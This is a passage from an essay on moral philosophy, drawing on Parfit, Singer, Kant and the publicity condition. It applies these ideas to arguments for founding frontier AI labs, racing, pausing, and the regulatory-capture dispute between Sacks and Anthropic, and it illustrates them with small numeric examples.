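Parfit makes the same point about theories. He calls a theory *universal* if it applies to everyone, and *collective* if it is meant to succeed when everyone follows it. The theory that each person should do what is best for himself is universal but not collective. When both suspects in the prisoner's dilemma confess, each has done the best he could for himself, so the theory hasn't failed by its own standard.

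Parfit is much less forgiving of moral theories, which are supposed to work for a whole community. He imagines two parents who can't communicate. Each can save either his own child from a harm or the other's child from a greater one. Most people believe parents should put their own children first, but if both do, both children suffer the greater harm. Parfit thinks this shows ordinary morality needs revising. He adds that governments ought to be able to stop putting their own citizens first when doing so would be better for all their citizens.

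Whether self-undermining counts against an argument depends on what the argument is supposed to achieve. If an advocate of a national race wants only an American victory, he can accept that both countries would be worse off if both raced, and his argument would be like the poker book. But Aschenbrenner also wants America to lead so that AI will be safer. If a race makes everyone less safe, it defeats part of his aim.

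The founders of careful labs are in a different position because they all say they want to avoid the same catastrophe. Parfit argues that people with a common aim can't face this kind of dilemma, in which each succeeds by his own standard but all do worse. If several such founders together raise the risk, they have failed to coordinate, or at least one has misjudged the facts, perhaps by overrating his own carefulness. The adoption test can then reveal a factual mistake without refuting the principle behind the founders' choice.

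Parfit also defends theories that do badly only when people *try* to follow them. He calls such a theory *self-effacing* if it recommends that people stop believing it, and thinks it could still be the best theory, since the aim of a theory is to be true rather than believed. *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) disputes his view that this kind of self-defeat is no fault. Whether or not he is right about moral theories, his defence is less useful for strategies. People adopt a strategy to get a result, so if adopting it makes the result worse, they should choose another, even if every claim in the argument for it is true.

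### What if everyone did that?

The philosopher Marcus Singer argued, most fully in a 1961 book, that if it would be disastrous for everyone to do something, nobody ought to do it. People use this *generalisation argument* to persuade each other to vote, though one vote hardly ever decides an election.

Taken literally, the argument "what if everyone did that?" would rule out harmless choices. If everyone became a doctor, nobody would grow food, but that is no reason to leave medical school. Singer therefore excluded acts that would also be disastrous if nobody did them. A world without doctors would be terrible too, so the argument doesn't apply to becoming one.

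This doesn't solve every case. As *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* recounts, the philosopher Brad Hooker considers sitting in a canoe that would sink if everyone sat in it, though nothing bad would happen if nobody did. Hooker proposes asking instead what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do it. Everyone can feel free to sit in the canoe or become a doctor, because most people won't want to.

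The answer then depends on how many people want to. For example, everyone in a nearly empty region can feel free to hunt, but if many more people move there and take up hunting, the animals may disappear. Similarly, very few people in 2015 had both the money and the desire to build a frontier AI lab, so permitting everyone to build one would have had little effect. It would have more effect once the first labs had shown that the business could be enormously valuable. The argument for founding a lab could therefore pass the test when a founder first makes it and fail ten years later, partly because the founder's success made others want to do the same.

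The answer also depends on how the act is described. This is a well-known problem for Immanuel Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could will as universal laws. *You Kant Dismiss Universalizability* (2014) explains that Kant wasn't simply asking whether the results would be horrible if everyone did the same. In the usual example, someone borrows money by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, so the trick wouldn't work.

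Kant thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. Many people would say he described the act too broadly. The principle could be "lie to a murderer to save a life" rather than "lie when it is useful", and hardly anyone would mind the narrower version as a universal law.

But someone who keeps adding details can make any act pass. The table shows how this could work for a new AI lab.

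| What the founder is doing | Who else it covers | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|
| **Building dangerous AI** | Every developer | Very little, because it leaves out his reason |
| **Building it because he believes he is more careful** | Careful founders and overconfident ones | Whether his reason is safe for other people to use |
| **Building it after outsiders have confirmed that he is more careful** | Founders with the same evidence | Whether more labs like his would help |
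| **Building it because he is the founder of this lab** | Nobody | Nothing |

A detail belongs in the description if the argument depends on it and the founder would accept the same reason from a rival. The second condition rules out the last row. It also rules out "our country can be trusted with superintelligence", unless the speaker can say what makes a country trustworthy and would accept the same argument from another country that met that standard.

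Consistency requires only that a reason count equally for anyone in the same position, so a lab with a six-month lead and a lab with no lead can act differently without being inconsistent. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two countries with the same values can have different best choices, with the frontrunner pausing and the laggard racing.

### Arguments that work only in secret

Some strategies work only if few people hear about them. Sidgwick believed that it could be right to do something secretly, or recommend it privately, when it would be wrong to recommend it openly. The philosopher Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer, in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, defend Sidgwick. (This Singer is Peter, not Marcus.)

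The opposing view is the *publicity condition*, now associated mainly with John Rawls. In *Publicity in morality* (2010), a reply to Sidgwick's defenders, Hooker describes it as the requirement that moral rules be suitable for everyone to know, teach and use to justify what they do. In *Rejecting the Publicity Condition* (2013), Eggleston distinguishes three versions of the condition and finds the usual arguments for them unsuccessful. Cholbi replies in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* (2020) that a moral theory isn't justified until it has faced public scrutiny.

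The case for founding a careful lab may be such an argument. In the earlier example with invented figures, one careful lab lowered the risk of catastrophe, but a second founder who wrongly thought he was just as careful more than undid the gain. A founder who foresaw this might start his lab and keep his reasons to himself.

His argument wouldn't be false just because it had to stay secret. But he would have to expect it to get out. If ten people know his reasons, and each has a 5% chance of revealing them in a given year, the chance that at least one does so in the first year is:

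1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Private plans can become public, as when a lawsuit revealed Altman's 2015 email about developing AI before Google. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from correcting mistakes, and a founder is badly placed to judge whether he is more careful than his rivals.

Cholbi's demand for scrutiny is therefore reasonable for strategies that put everyone at risk, even if Eggleston is right about moral theories in general. The demand still allows some secrets. For example, inspectors can announce that they will make surprise visits without giving the dates, and the public can judge whether the policy is sensible.

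### Faults in the arguer and faults in the argument

Suppose a man who sells fire extinguishers tells you that your office needs more of them. He has an interest in saying so, but you can check whether he is right by counting the extinguishers.

David Sacks has repeatedly accused Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes his original accusation, that the company had a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Sacks has since made the same charge against Amodei's proposed law to control the pace of AI, according to Axios' "AI leaders beg".

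The accusation combines three claims:

- Anthropic wants rules in order to shut out competitors.
- The rules would shut them out.
- The rules would be bad even if they didn't.

Only Sacks's claim about Anthropic's motives concerns the arguer, and he doesn't always rely on it. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports that he conceded that Anthropic's motive might be ideological. He also objected to the policy itself, calling it "excessively heavy-handed" to require companies to get Washington's permission before releasing models or selling chips. That objection could be correct even if Anthropic's motives were perfect.

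The effect on competitors doesn't depend on motives either. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the biggest labs already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Amodei, quoted in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), answers that Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that disadvantage frontier companies.

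The details of a rule can show which of them is right. Suppose a law makes a lab wait 90 days before using a powerful new model to build the next one. If the wait applies only to the lab in the lead, a rival three months behind can catch up. If it applies to every lab, the leader stays three months ahead. Amodei's law would disadvantage Anthropic in the first case and protect its lead in the second.

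Motives do matter when we have to take somebody's word for something. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. An independent expert would warn you 90% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't, so after her warning you should put the chance at:

0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

A company that profits from alarm might warn you 90% of the time if the danger was real and 60% of the time if it wasn't. After its warning, the chance is:

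0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

The company's warning is worth much less than the expert's, but it still isn't evidence that you are safe.

Claims by people who profit from faster AI development deserve the same skepticism. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need to grow, so Huang's assurance that the danger is zero needs as much checking as Amodei's warnings. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes successful lobbying against an AI order in May. *Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI are all spending money on politics to influence AI rules. If a financial interest were enough to refute an argument, we would have to reject almost every argument made by people in the industry.

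Dave Karpf thinks that Amodei is sincere but that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. Karpf's best criticisms would hold even if Amodei had no stake in the company. Banks accept government supervisors in their offices because the law requires it and regulators can impose heavy fines, whereas Anthropic chose to invite its evaluators in. Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators, and he expects them to end up applying for jobs at Anthropic if they earn a fifth of what its staff earn for similar work. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen. A government could reduce these problems by giving evaluators legal powers and paying them well out of a levy on all the labs.

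Sacks and Karpf both worry about capture but want opposite remedies. Sacks wants fewer special rules for AI, while Karpf wants regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission to be tougher. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, likewise wants regulation but doesn't want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. The charge of capture is a reason to keep the labs from writing the rules, but it doesn't determine how strict the rules should be.

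Sacks also criticizes the labs on their own terms. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports the advice Sacks gave them in September. If they didn't want to build superintelligence, he wrote, the easiest way was "for you to agree not to build it", and they should stop pretending the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

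This is a fair challenge to companies that call for a slowdown while racing each other. But competition law can punish rivals who agree to limit what they produce. Sacks is recommending something illegal if that law covers a pact to slow down. Otherwise, the labs can't use it as an excuse for not making one. The government could settle the matter by stating which safety agreements are lawful, while still forbidding the labs to fix prices.

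Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products do. One objection, which doesn't depend on his motives, is that liability works well for ordinary accidents but not for catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. That gives it a twentieth of the incentive it needs to be careful.

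### When only some people obey

Philosophers distinguish *full compliance*, in which everyone does what a principle requires, from *partial compliance*, in which some people don't. Parfit's example is how much the rich should give to the poor. If all the rich gave, the best amount might be a quarter or half of each person's income. If hardly any gave, a principle of doing the most good could require one generous person to give away nearly everything.

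Lab leaders often talk about both situations, which can make them sound inconsistent even though they aren't contradicting themselves. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said at Davos in January 2026 that they would prefer a slower pace. By September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives who didn't think they could safely slow the race on their own. They are in the same position as the fisherman who campaigns for a catch limit while still fishing hard.

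Suppose there are five labs. Slowing down costs a lab 5 points and makes all five labs, including itself, safer by 2 points each.

| Labs that slow down | Result for each lab that slows down | Result for each lab that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | – | 0 |
| **1** | −3 | 2 |
| **2** | −1 | 4 |
| **3** | 1 | 6 |
| **4** | 3 | 8 |
| **5** | 5 | – |

Slowing down easily passes the adoption test, which compares the top row with the bottom one. But a lab that slows down alone loses 3 points. Parfit discusses a threshold, *k*, which is the smallest number of contributors at which each does better than if nobody had contributed. Here *k* is three. He thinks parents who could contribute to something that benefits all their children each ought to do so if they expect at least *k* people to contribute. Contributors still do worse than free riders, so this is a moral demand and may need enforcing.

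By this standard, some of the labs' conditions are too strict. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safeguards only if every competitor with highly capable models has strong safeguards. In the example, a lab with that policy would wait for four others, even though joining two would already be better than racing.

Planning only for full compliance is also a mistake. If everybody obeyed a pause, nobody would need inspectors, so a plan tested on that assumption would leave them out. Hooker avoids a similar problem by judging moral rules as if 90% of people accepted them, but critics have asked why it should be 90%. Michael Ridge would average the results over every level of acceptance, and Holly Smith would use whichever level gives the best result. Anyone planning a pause can avoid this dispute by estimating who would comply and checking what happens if the estimate is wrong.

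The reflexive test has the same weakness. Suppose four labs are equally likely to build superintelligence first. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if one of the two careful labs wins and 30% if one of the two reckless labs wins, so the total risk is 20%. The careful labs then withdraw because they decide their argument for racing fails the adoption test. Even if each withdrawal reduces the pressure to race enough to lower the risk by 2 percentage points, the total rises to 26%. If all four labs had followed the test, they would not have raced each other at all.

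A rule of abandoning any strategy that fails the test therefore passes the adoption test but can fail the effects test. Precautions can fail Steel's consistency requirement in a similar way. By Parfit's reasoning, this shows that people shouldn't treat the reflexive test's result as an order, not that the test is wrong about arguments. When an argument for building AI fails, a lab loses one reason to build, but it may have others, and it would need a separate argument for quitting. In the example, the careful labs have a good reason to stay, because the risk is lower with them in the race. The reckless labs will say the same about themselves, so outsiders need evidence of which labs are careful.

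### Using the test well

1. **Identify the aim.** If the aim is for one side to win, harm to everyone else doesn't make the argument self-defeating, though it may be a good reason to reject the aim.
2. **Describe the group without using names.** Include every feature the argument relies on, and check whether outsiders can tell who has it.
3. **Try several levels of compliance.** Work out what happens if everyone acts on the argument, if only the most scrupulous people do, and if the people you actually expect to act on it do.
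4. **Look for the missing premise.** If the argument fails, ask what its defender could add or give up to rescue it, and what evidence would support the change.
5. **Keep motives separate.** Consider them only when you have to take someone's word for something, and then discount everyone with a similar stake by the same amount.
6. **Test the alternatives too.** A strategy that fails may still be better than the others available.
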